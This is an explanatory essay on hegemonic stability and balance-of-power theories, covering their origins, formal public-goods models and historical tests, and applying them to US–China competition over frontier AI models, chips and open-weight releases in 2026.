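# Hegemonic Stability, the Balance of Power and Great-Power Competition over Advanced Technology

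## The two theories and the contest they are applied to

In the study of international relations, hegemonic stability theory and balance-of-power theory are two accounts of what happens when one state becomes much stronger than the others. According to hegemonic stability theory, an open and orderly international system needs such a state, a hegemon, to set and enforce the main rules. According to balance-of-power theory, states act to stop any one state from dominating them, so they tend to check concentrations of power. Scholars developed both theories by studying trade, money, armies and alliances. Analysts now apply the same vocabulary to artificial intelligence, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

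### Anarchy, great powers and polarity

Both theories start from anarchy, which in international relations means the lack of any authority above states, not chaos. A company cheated by a supplier can go to court and have the judgment enforced, but a government whose neighbour breaks a treaty must rely on its own strength or on allies whose promises it cannot enforce either. Anarchy persists even when one state dominates. Monteiro argues in *Unrest Assured* that the United States had no equal after the Cold War, yet other states kept wide freedom to go their own way on matters they cared about more than Washington did.

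*Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the usual definition of a great power, or "pole", as a state that holds an especially large share of the resources states can use and excels in all of them at once, including population, territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and competent institutions. Saudi Arabia's oil alone therefore does not make it a pole. Polarity is the number of poles. According to the paper, it is widely accepted that the world was multipolar before 1945, with four or more poles, bipolar by about 1950, and unipolar by the 1990s. In 2006 the United States produced 46 percent of the combined GDP of the seven major powers and accounted for about 66 percent of their military spending.

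Figures like these measure power as resources, not power as influence, meaning whether other governments do what the strong state wants. Ikenberry and colleagues reserve "unipolarity" for the resources and "hegemony" for the political relationship. A state can have far more resources than influence. After the First World War the United States had the world's most powerful economy, but Krasner (1976) found in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that its government made little effort to open world trade. In 1930 Congress raised tariffs and set off a wave of protectionism abroad.

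Writers also disagree about how much influence a hegemon must have. For Monteiro, a hegemon controls the external behaviour of all other states, which ends anarchy. Most work on hegemonic stability requires only that a hegemon be strong enough to set and enforce the main rules while other states still govern themselves. Only this weaker definition fits Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

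### Where the theories come from

Hegemonic stability theory grew out of an argument about the Great Depression. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian who had helped to design the Marshall Plan, asked in *The World in Depression* (1973) why the slump of 1929 was so wide, so deep and so long. He answered that no country was looking after the world economy. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote the central passage, which lists three jobs that some country has to do: keep its market open to goods that producers elsewhere cannot sell, lend abroad long-term when business is bad, and supply cash to banks in a panic. Britain had done these jobs until 1913. In 1929, Kindleberger wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." In 1931 a banking crisis began in Vienna, a minor financial centre. Nobody contained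 it, and it spread to Berlin and then to London and New York.

Kindleberger inferred this from one catastrophe, and there was a serious rival explanation from the start. The economist Milton Friedman blamed the Depression mainly on bad monetary policy in the United States. If he was right, a competent American central bank could have prevented much of the damage without anyone leading the world. Kindleberger thought Friedman's explanation relied too heavily on one cause and one country.

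Krasner turned the historical argument into a general claim about trade. A large, advanced economy trades less relative to its output than a small one does, and its workers and capital move more easily into new industries. It therefore loses least if trade stops, and can threaten to stop it to get its way. Open trade also raises its income, and speeds its growth while it keeps its technological lead. So a rising hegemon has reason to want open trade, and it can bring others in by offering access to its market, a currency they can trust and loans, and occasionally by using force. Krasner tested the claim against six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and judged that it explained three well and three only in part.

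Robert Gilpin applied the idea to war and peace in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a great war decides which state leads, and the winner writes rules that suit it. The cost of upholding those rules then rises while wealth and technology spread to other states, until one of them is strong enough to challenge the leader.

Balance-of-power thinking is much older (David Hume wrote an essay on it in 1752), but its modern form comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz reasoned that under anarchy, nobody will rescue a state that a stronger one attacks, so every government has to treat a large concentration of power elsewhere as a possible danger, whatever the strong state's present intentions. Governments can respond by building up their own capabilities, which is internal balancing, or by allying with others, which is external balancing.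 They can also side with the stronger state, which is bandwagoning, but then they depend on its goodwill. A balance can form without any state aiming for it, because each is looking after itself.

Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, which depend not only on a state's strength but also on how near it is, how well its forces suit attack, and how aggressive its intentions look. This accounts for a fact that the simpler theory has trouble explaining, which is that after 1945 the countries of Western Europe allied with the United States, the stronger of the two superpowers, against the Soviet Union, the closer one.

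The two theories differ on how second-rank states respond to a leader. After the Soviet collapse, Waltz expected new great powers to appear soon and restore a balance. Wohlforth replied in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. He thought the American lead was so large that balancing would be too great a burden for other states, and that they would do better to go along. But part of the disagreement is only apparent, because hegemonic stability theory is mostly about rules and exchange, while balance-of-power theory is mostly about who holds the means of coercion. A government can rely on the leader's market and currency while building up industries that would let it manage without them. This is usually called hedging, and neither theory in its simple form accounts for it well.

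### Three meanings of "stability"

Much of the debate goes wrong because scholars use "stability" to mean different things. Kindleberger and Krasner were mainly concerned with open exchange, which Krasner measured by falling tariffs, trade growing relative to national income, and less trade confined to regional blocs. Security scholars more often mean the absence of war between great powers. Some scholars mean durability, either of the leader's position or of the number of poles.

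Waltz moved between these meanings. According to Monteiro, Waltz defined a stable system in 1964 as one that lasts and adjusts peacefully. By 1979 he had dropped peace from the definition, and in 1993 he called it a mistake to have combined the two. Wohlforth then put peace back in. Monteiro stops using the word "stability" altogether, with some justification. He counts the United States as at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. None of these wars was between great powers, so an order that counts as peaceful because it avoids great-power war can still be violent.

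The years from 1900 to 1913 show that an order can become more stable in one sense and less stable in others. By Krasner's figures, trade rose relative to national income in every major trading state except the United States, and it became less regional in three of the four cases with data. The order was therefore becoming more stable in the sense of open exchange. Over the same period, Britain's position weakened. Its share of world trade was more than twice that of its nearest rival around 1900, but only 1.2 times as large by 1913. Its income per head fell from slightly above the American level to 8 percent below it, though it kept a two-to-one lead over France in foreign investment. The great powers went to war in 1914. Growing trade had not meant that either Britain's position or the peace was secure.

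Claims about AI need the same care, because a lasting American lead, open access to American models, and peace between the United States and China are different outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### The AI contest in late 2026

American companies make the strongest AI models, known as frontier AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models over time using an index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on a separate index by the research group Epoch AI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind.

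Chinese developers are the closest competitors, and they publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. By that measure, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The size of the lag depends a good deal on how it is measured. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. All these comparisons cover only public models, so the gap between the laboratories' internal models could be quite different.

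The American advantage is much larger in hardware, but it is not America's alone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which covers events up to July 2026, goes through the supply chain layer by layer:

- **Processors.** The American firm NVIDIA designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is more than eleven times what the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC together have at 7 nanometres, the generation beyond which export controls make it hard for them to go.
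- **Memory.** Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85 percent of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Micron, an American company, has the rest.
- **Chipmaking machines.** The United States and its partners have a monopoly on advanced equipment. Chinese factories still depend on firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan for tools, spare parts and servicing.
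- **Raw materials.** Here the advantage is China's. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials, and it does nearly all the refining of two rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, that go into almost all high-performance magnets, including those in chipmaking tools.

Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Chips are the one that Chinese developers complain about. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that computing power was the main source of the gap with the United States, and that the gaps in talent and models followed from it.

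Both governments treat all this as a question of power, for both economic and military reasons. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a two-country race in which a lead in AI could turn into a lead in many other industries, as well as in intelligence and weapons. It also finds that Washington is concentrating on the most capable models, while Beijing is trying to get cheap, good-enough ones into use across its own economy and abroad. Beijing's strategy is a bid for influence with fewer resources, and it has had some success. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese models made up 41 percent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, compared with 31 percent for American ones.

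Events in 2026 made the stakes more concrete. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on a large scale. Rhodium Group points out that Chinese organisations cannot repair the flaws Mythos finds until Chinese models have the same ability. The head of the Chinese security company 360 called this "one-way transparency". Governments friendly to Washington worried instead about losing access to such models. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, somebody found a way around its safeguards, and an export-control shutdown cut off every user. Officials in other capitals had now seen that a model running on its supplier's computers is an excludable good, meaning one that the supplier can withhold.

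Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar. This fairly describes who leads in AI, but a pole in the full sense has to excel in every kind of capability, and AI is only one. Segal also points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI understand their systems better than any regulator does, which is more awkward for both theories because Waltz and Krasner wrote about states. Early in 2026, the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons while American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. But leading states have relied on privately controlled capabilities before. The Bank of England, which did Britain's emergency lending in the nineteenth century, was privately owned until 1946.

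## How a dominant state supplies order: hegemonic stability theory

Hegemonic stability theory rests on the economics of public goods. A benefit is a public good if the supplier cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one user's enjoyment leaves no less for the others. Kindleberger thought that stability in the world economy was a public good. When one country's central bank stops a banking panic, banks elsewhere become safer too, including banks in countries that contributed nothing. Every government would therefore prefer that another government pay for stability, and no one provides it if they all wait for someone else to pay.

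### When one state will pay for everyone

The economist Mancur Olson worked out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) when this problem solves itself. Suppose a good is worth V to all states together and costs C to supply. A state that receives a share s of the benefit gains sV, so it will pay the whole cost by itself if

sV > C

or, which is the same thing, if s is larger than C/V. Olson called a group with at least one such member a "privileged group".

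Suppose the good's total value to all states, V, is 100 and its cost, C, is 20. A state that receives 25 percent of the value gains 25, pays 20 and ends up 5 better off, so it supplies the good even if no other state helps. The other states gain 75 without paying. A state that receives 15 percent would gain 15 and pay 20, so it does not supply the good alone. If no state's share is larger than 15 percent, none will act alone, and the good may not be supplied even though it is worth five times its cost.

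The hegemon therefore doesn't need to be generous. It supplies order because it is so large that much of the benefit comes back to it. The formula also predicts that as the leader's share drifts down from 25 percent, nothing changes until it drops below 20 percent, when the supply stops. Kindleberger's account of Britain in 1929 fits this well, but his account of the United States does not, because the country was large enough to gain from leading and still refused. The formula assumes that a government recognises its interest, which it must do before it can act on it.

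The ratio of cost to value matters as much as the size of the leading state. If the good cost 2 instead of 20, any state with more than a 2 percent share would supply it, and a hegemon would be unnecessary.

Now take two states with 15 percent each. Together they gain 30, so if each pays 10, each is 5 better off. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory simply assumes states cannot act collectively in this way, and he thought they probably could. He also argued that a hegemon's decline might improve matters. Suppose that an extension of the good would be worth another 70 and cost another 20. The state with 25 percent would gain 17.5 from the extension, so it would not pay for it alone. The two states with 15 percent would gain 21 between them, so together they would. If the old leader shrank to 15 percent and another state grew to match it, the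 world could therefore have more of the good, with the cost divided more evenly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted this conclusion but thought that Snidal had defended it badly, and built a different model to support it.

Neither of the two states can free-ride, because the good disappears if either drops out, but they can haggle over how to split the cost. Any split in which each pays between 5 and 15 leaves both better off, and each would prefer to pay only 5. Adding a third state of the same size makes free-riding possible again, since any two are enough to supply the good and each state would prefer that the other two pay. Hausken and Plümper model joint leadership as this kind of problem in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*. Several stable arrangements are possible, and the would-be leaders disagree about which to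 choose because they disagree about who should help to pay.

### Benevolent and coercive hegemony

Snidal also pointed out that writers had been treating two theories as one. In Kindleberger's benevolent version, the leader bears the burden of supplying order, and other states benefit without contributing. In Gilpin's coercive version, the leader makes other states contribute, much as a government collects taxes, and may keep a large share for itself.

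In the example, a benevolent leader with a 25 percent share nets 5 and everyone else nets 75. If the same leader can collect 15 from the others, it nets 20 and they net 60. If it can collect 40, it nets 45 and they net 35. It then makes a profit at their expense, but they are still better off than they would be with no order. They lose from the arrangement as a whole only if the leader takes more than 75.

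Coercion also allows a state with a smaller stake in the order to lead. If a state can collect an amount T from others, it will supply the good when sV + T is greater than C, so a state with a 15 percent share will supply it if it can collect more than 5. However, a coercive leader needs more power over other states than a benevolent one does, and forcing them to pay has its own costs.

Real hegemons have done both. In Krasner's account, Britain offered continental farmers access to its growing market and forced India into the world economy. After 1945 the United States put up with Japanese import restrictions, but used its economic hold over Britain to break up the system of trade preferences within the British Empire.

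Russett, in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?* (1985), doubted that the goods were public. He argued that many of the benefits of the American order were private, went particularly to the United States, and helped it keep control. If so, both versions overstate how much the leader did for everyone else.

### Krasner's test on trade

If the theory is right, trade should open when one state is far ahead and close when none is. Krasner measured the lead as the ratio of the top state to its nearest rival in income per head, size of economy, share of world trade and share of foreign investment. He then compared these ratios with the openness of trade in six periods.

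| Period | The leading state | Trade | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising; by 1880 its income per head was 1.3 times the American and its trade 2.2 times the French | Opening | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Britain slipping | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain slipping further | Opening, though tariffs stayed up | In part |
| 1919–1939 | United States ahead, but in the 1920s its trade was only 1.26 times its nearest rival's | Closing | In part |
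| 1945–1960 | United States far ahead; in the early 1950s its foreign investment was more than seven times its nearest rival's | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to early 1970s | United States slipping; its lead in income per head fell from 2.05 times to 1.31 times | Opening further | In part |

Even in the first period, trade opened only as far as British influence reached. The United States, whose economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, kept its high tariffs throughout.

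Krasner noticed that policy lagged behind power in all three awkward periods. Britain kept free trade long after its lead had begun to shrink. The United States adopted free trade late and kept it as its own lead shrank. He suggested that governments change course only after a shock, and that between shocks their past choices create groups who want existing policy to continue. The potato famine of the 1840s prompted Britain to abolish its grain tariffs. Free trade then enriched exporters and the bankers of the City of London, who later resisted any retreat from it. In the United States, a century of protection had produced industries that wanted more of it and congressional committees that rarely refused them. Much of Congress's power over tariffs moved to the president only after the shock of the Depression.

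I think most historians would find this plausible, but it weakens the theory considerably. If policy can lag behind power by decades and change only after a catastrophe, very few sequences of events could count against the theory, and six periods with two hegemons are already a small sample. Krasner himself also expected openness without a hegemon in a world of many small, highly developed states, because all of them would gain from free trade and none could use the threat of closure against the rest.

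### Cooperation after a hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane offered another explanation for why trade stayed open as the American lead shrank. Governments had built what he called international regimes, or sets of principles, rules and procedures around which their expectations converge. The trade regime was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Keohane accepted that American power had helped create such regimes, but he argued that they are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive in conditions where nobody could have founded them.

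Keohane's reasoning starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory is dirtying the washing at a laundry next door. Moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, and stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to clean up, and both gain without anyone forcing them. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and free bargaining, none of which governments have with each other. Keohane concluded that governments miss many deals that would suit all of them, and that they set up regimes to make such deals possible.

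Under GATT, for example, a government that imposed a discriminatory tariff on one neighbour broke a rule that other governments also relied on, and the rules entitled the injured party to retaliate. Governments did not have to renegotiate the basic principles each time a new issue came up, and they could trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. For the two states with 15 percent shares, a regime could fix the split at 10 each and make it obvious if one had not paid.

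The evidence for Keohane's view is that economic cooperation did not collapse in the 1970s and 1980s. How much this proves depends on whether American hegemony had ended. Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, recalled arguing that the United States had lost its ability to make and enforce the rules. Russett disagreed, because he thought American resources had declined but control over outcomes had not declined by much, especially once security was taken into account. If he was right, the cooperation of the 1980s still took place under a hegemon, and it is weak evidence on whether institutions can sustain cooperation without one.

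Other critics questioned why a hegemon would want free trade. A country large enough to move world prices can gain from a tariff, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there. The political scientist John Conybeare argued that hegemons therefore have the most to gain from exploiting weaker states. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the critics had overstated their case. A leader that will deal with the same states for decades has a reputation to protect. The gain from a tariff may also be small. Gowa cites an estimate by the economic historian McCloskey that free trade cost Britain at most 4 percent of its national income compared with the best possible tariff. The economist Douglas Irwin put the immediate loss at about half a percent, and thought that Britain gained overall once other countries had followed its example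 and cut their own tariffs.

Gowa also defended the assumption that trade is a public good, even though a country can shut its market to some states and not others. The assumption highlights real obstacles to cooperation, since each government's best policy depends on what it expects the others to do, and it cannot see everything they are doing. Small groups face these obstacles too, so two middle-sized states will not automatically take the place of a missing hegemon. Her main criticism was that the theory neglects the politics of trade under anarchy, where a trading partner may later become an enemy.

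### Why a larger leader may want a smaller club

By the 2000s, tests of the theory on trade had given mixed results. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, considered the theory largely discredited but still wanted to know how the size of the leading state affects cooperation. They modeled states contributing repeatedly to a public good.

In each round, the leading state names a group of contributors and demands a level of effort, a, from each. A state of size w then produces w × a^b of the good at a cost of a^c, where b is between 0 and 1 and c is greater than 1, so each extra unit of effort produces less and costs more. The parameters are set so that no state, not even the largest, gains by contributing alone. There is therefore no privileged group, and cooperation has to rest on a threat. If any member fails to contribute, the leader stops the whole scheme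 for several rounds.

The threat to shut down the scheme if any state cheats has two weaknesses. First, a small state's own contribution has little effect on what it receives, so it is tempted to cheat, especially when the leader demands a lot of effort. Second, the leader must convince every state that it would end a valuable scheme because one state cheated. The smaller the cheating state, the more attractive it is for the leader to continue without it. A large leader wants a great deal of effort, so it can keep only the larger states in the scheme.

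Stone and colleagues simulated 25 kinds of international system, drawing 2,000 random examples of each. They held the combined size of all possible contributors at 2. As the leader's size grew from 0.65 to 1, the combined size of those that took part fell from 0.88 to 0.64 in systems with many small states, and from 1.25 to 1.09 in systems with fewer and larger states. This is close to the opposite of the traditional theory, in which a stronger leader broadens cooperation.

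The model then lets the leader pay a fee to exclude states that do not contribute. Free-riding disappears, and every state joins because it would otherwise get nothing. For any fee, a leader above a certain size prefers to pay it. If exclusion is too expensive, large leaders instead build institutions, which catch cheats sooner and so make up for the weakness of the leaders' threats. The usual view is that a state provides institutions because it is strong enough to do so.

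The period just after 1945 is then hard to explain, because the American lead was enormous and Washington nevertheless built open, multilateral institutions. Stone and colleagues answer that the Soviet threat made shutting out allies too damaging for the United States, which needed them to be prosperous.

This may well be right, but they did not measure the cost of exclusion in 1945, so it is an explanation after the fact. The model is also limited because the leader has to demand the same effort from every member. They concede that it could bring everyone in if it set a separate quota for each country, and real leaders often do make separate deals, as the United States did when it tolerated Japan's import restrictions. The trade-off between demanding more effort and including more members is also only a tendency. In a worked example with six states, it appears clearly for one distribution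 of sizes, intermittently for another, and not at all for a third.

### Which AI goods are public?

Ndzendze and Marwala (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, apply the theory to AI and war rather than trade. They suggest that conflict is less likely around the state with the most advanced military AI as long as that state's relative economic weight is stable or growing. The danger would rise when a rival closes the gap in military AI spending. They illustrate this with hypothetical figures and do not test it. As a real-world example, they note that Chinese companies received 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2017 and that a trade war with the United States followed. This is thin evidence because it concerns start-up funding and a trade dispute, while their claim is about military spending and armed conflict.

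Their argument is stronger when they ask where companies fit into a theory about states. They cite combined research budgets of $54 billion, across all subjects, for six American technology companies, and compare this with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020.

The original case for needing a hegemon depends on whether the goods it supplies are public. AI goods differ a lot in this respect, but Ndzendze and Marwala do not ask which of them are public.

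| Good | Can the supplier keep others out? | Does one user leave less for the rest? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Technical standards | Not if the specification is open; sometimes, through patents or certification | No, and wider use often makes them more valuable | Mostly public |
| Open-weight models | Not after release | Not the model itself, but the computers that run it | Public, but needs private inputs |
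| Access to frontier models | Yes, by closing accounts | Somewhat, because computing capacity is limited | Excludable |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Private |

The public-goods version of the theory covers only the first three rows, and even there a hegemon may not be necessary. A safety paper is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, so C/V is small and many states, or single companies, can afford to produce one. The exception is research that requires access to the strongest models, which the leader's companies control. Governments and companies mostly want to settle on the same standard but fight over whose it will be; the problem is seldom that everyone waits for someone else to pay. A dominant state helps them settle on one because others expect its choice to win.

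The strongest open-weight models come from China, the challenger, even though the high cost of training would make a benevolent leader the obvious supplier. Presumably Chinese developers and their government expect something else in return, such as customers or influence. A released model cannot be taken back, but its developer has not promised to release the next one, whereas Kindleberger's leader had to be ready to lend in every panic.

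For excludable goods, the condition sV > C no longer determines who will supply them. In the earlier example, the state with a 15 percent share gains 15 from a good that costs 20 and is worth 85 to everyone else. It comes out ahead if it can charge the others a total of 6. Frontier models therefore need paying customers and would exist without a hegemon.

The ability to exclude others gives the leader leverage, and the amount depends on their alternatives. Suppose access to the best American model is worth 10 to a government that can download a Chinese open-weight model worth 7. That government will give up at most 3, in money or policy concessions, to keep the American model. American influence therefore depends on the gap between the two models, however valuable the better one is. Leverage is greater with chips because the alternatives are worse.

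If the results of Stone and colleagues carry over to AI, the United States should be inclined to sell access selectively, because it is a very large leader and can close an account with almost no effort. The main reason for more openness would be the one they think mattered in 1945. A friendly government that loses access to American models can turn to Chinese ones, and the more Washington worries about this, the more open its policy should be.

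That leaves the goods that nobody can sell, such as warnings about dangerous capabilities or tests that every country can use. In "The Kindleberger Trap" (2017), the American political scientist Joseph Nye worried about goods like these. He feared that a rising China might do too little, while most people feared that it would be too strong. China might ride free on an international order that the United States was no longer willing to maintain, just as the United States had ridden free when Britain weakened between the wars.

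In AI, the United States and China are probably each large enough to pay for most such goods alone. But each may wait for the other to do so, or may count the other's gains as its own losses. Suppose each would get 25 from a good that costs 20, but treats every 4 points gained by its rival as 1 point lost. The good is then worth only 18.75 to each (25 minus 6.25), so neither will supply it.

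## When states combine against the strongest: balance-of-power theory

Waltz thought that governments under anarchy must generally count a rival's gains as their own losses. His argument in *Theory of International Politics* assumes that states live under anarchy, that they want at least to survive, and that they all have to do the same basic jobs, such as taxing, policing and defending themselves. States therefore differ mainly in how much power they have.

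When one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the others arm or look for allies, even if that state seems friendly. Governments that do neither tend to lose wars, and the survivors copy whatever worked for the winners. Waltz compared this to a market, where firms that ignore a rival's cheaper method go bankrupt and the remaining firms become more alike. Prussia's conscript army beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and by 1874 Austria-Hungary, France and Russia had all introduced universal conscription.

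States usually don't side with the strongest power, and Waltz explained why by comparing them with politicians who want their party's nomination. While the race is open, the candidates combine to stop the front-runner. Once somebody has clearly won, the losers rush to support the winner, because they can share in the victory and have little to fear from it. A state that helps another to dominate the system has a great deal to fear, so Waltz concluded that states will resist a concentration of power and that it will not last. "In international politics, success leads to failure," he wrote, in a passage that Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes as typical of this view.

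In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz conceded that his theory could predict that a balance would return but not when. This makes the prediction very hard to refute, because even after decades of dominance by one state, its defenders can reply that the balance is still to come.

### Threat instead of power

Walt kept most of this reasoning but held that states respond to threats, not to power alone. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), he uses this to explain why the American alliance system became larger and stronger than the Soviet one during the Cold War. Two oceans separated the United States from Europe and Asia, where it wanted no territory. The Soviet Union was next door to many medium-sized countries and had a large army suited to conquest and leaders openly committed to spreading communism. Walt also points to the coalition that drove Iraq out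 of Kuwait in 1991. Its members were far stronger than Iraq, so they cannot have been trying to restore an equal distribution of power.

Whether Western Europe was balancing in 1949 depends on the version of the theory. By Walt's definition it was, because it allied against the state that threatened it most. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) counts an alliance as balancing only if it aims to check the state that might come to dominate the whole system. If that state was the United States, Western Europe was bandwagoning by this second definition.

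Walt's version fits more cases, partly because it is more flexible. After an alliance has formed, a historian can nearly always find a threatening intention to explain it. But Walt's version, unlike Waltz's, also implies that a very strong state can prevent a coalition against itself by behaving with restraint.

### How a state can respond

Besides arming, allying and bandwagoning, states have several less committed ways to deal with a stronger one.

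| Response | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Builds up its own capabilities | From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain's |
| External balancing | Allies with others against the stronger state | The French Republic and tsarist Russia allied against Germany in 1894 |
| Bandwagoning | Sides with the stronger state | Italy joined Germany's war on France in June 1940, when France was already losing |
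| Buck-passing | Leaves others to bear the cost of balancing | For much of the 1930s Britain relied on the French army to hold Germany on land, and put little money into its own |
| Hedging | Cooperates with the stronger state while keeping or building the means to do without it | In 1966 France left NATO's military command but stayed in the alliance, with a nuclear force of its own |
| Soft balancing | Obstructs the stronger state through diplomacy and institutions, without arming against it | In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed a UN resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq |

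Italy sided with Germany in 1940 to get a share of the spoils, not because it was giving in to a threat. Schweller argued that states often bandwagon for profit in this way, and that scholars who think of bandwagoning as surrender underestimate how common it is.

Buck-passing is a form of the free-riding problem in hegemonic stability theory. Stopping a would-be conqueror is a public good for every state it might have conquered later, so each would prefer that another state do the fighting. Kaufman and colleagues therefore expect the conqueror's neighbours to balance most readily, because they are likely to be attacked next and can fight on the defensive. They expect very weak states to hide or bandwagon, since their contribution would make no difference. States in the middle will often hedge, cooperating with the strong state while encouraging others to resist it.

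Soft balancing is the most disputed of these terms. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul introduced it in 2005 to describe resistance to American policy that stopped short of a military alliance. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that it was no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. Their objection was reasonable, because allies quarrelled with Washington throughout the Cold War, and if every quarrel counts as balancing, the claim that states are balancing can never be disproved. The term is useful only for obstruction that aims to limit the strong state's power in general. The French and German position in 2003 may not fit that definition, since it could have been simple disagreement about Iraq.

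### Five centuries of alliances

The standard evidence for the theory comes from Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) asked whether coalitions also form against states whose power is mainly naval and commercial. They treated Europe and the wider maritime world as two systems, each with its own leading power. For each system over the last five centuries, they compared how concentrated military power was with how often the other great powers allied against the leader and how large those alliances were.

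Levy and Thompson (2007) argue in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that Europe's great powers often combined against the leading land power when it came close to dominating the continent, but not merely because it ranked first. At sea, by contrast, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller the more naval power it had, and great powers were more likely to ally with the leader than against it.

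Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. A large army can seize land and replace a government, which a navy mostly can't do. The states that build large navies have also usually wanted markets more than territory in Europe. *By Land or by Sea*, a 2025 essay by a historian at the US Naval War College, draws much the same contrast between continental states, which compete for territory, and maritime states, which see money as the source of power. Other governments may resent a sea power's dominance of trade, but they fear invasion much more. They can also use the sea power's help against a dangerous neighbour and profit from the trade it protects.

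There are exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain. The view that sea powers are less threatening also applies only to relations among great powers. Britain's navy could not conquer France, but it helped Britain take India, and in the Opium War it forced China to open its ports. Levy and Thompson themselves doubted in 2007 that either pattern would carry over to other systems.

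David Blagden raised a different objection in *Sea Powers, Continental Powers, and Balancing Theory* (2011), an exchange with Levy and Thompson. He argued that by counting alliances, they had missed internal balancing. Germany, for example, never formed a coalition against British naval power, but it spent enormous sums on battleships with Britain in mind. Levy and Thompson replied that they had set out to explain coalitions because other scholars were puzzled by the lack of one against the United States.

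Alliances are also easier to interpret than naval building. A treaty usually makes fairly clear whom it is against, whereas a country may build warships to fight the leading power, to fight a neighbour or to keep its shipyards in business. The test is good evidence that great powers seldom ally against the leading sea power, but because of Blagden's objection it only weakly supports the claim that they accept its lead.

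Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided alliances but consistently armed and imitated their rivals' military advances. If so, Waltz was more accurate about arming and imitation than about alliances, and anyone who looks only for coalitions will miss most balancing.

### Two thousand years outside modern Europe

Waltz claimed that his theory held wherever independent states compete, but almost all the evidence came from modern Europe, where scholars had developed the idea. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) therefore studied eight other cases, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases included the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East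 Asia from 1300 to 1900. For each case, they asked whether power stayed divided among several states and, if it did not, whether the other states had at least tried to balance.

They found no general tendency towards balance. Kaufman and colleagues, who report the same project at book length, write that the outcome in their cases was hegemony "over and over again". States often tried to prevent it. In 853 BCE a coalition that included Damascus, Hamath and Israel fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria, and apparently stopped it. The coalition fell apart about a decade later, and Assyria then conquered most of the region. In China, the state of Qin faced six main rivals, which allied against it several times. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, and had conquered all six by 221 BCE.

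The researchers give several reasons why balancing fails:

- **Free-riding.** Each state hopes that others will do the fighting, and an aspiring hegemon can buy off the waverers.
- **Uncertainty.** States may not know which rival is the real danger. By weakening the old hegemon, they can clear the way for a new one.
- **Resistance at home.** Copying a rival's army or tax system hurts people who do well under the old one, and they may be strong enough to block reform. Elections can have a similar effect. Waltz cites Stanley Baldwin's remark that his party would have lost the next election if he had called for British rearmament in 1935.
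- **Profitable conquest.** If a state can govern and tax what it conquers, each victory makes the next one easier.

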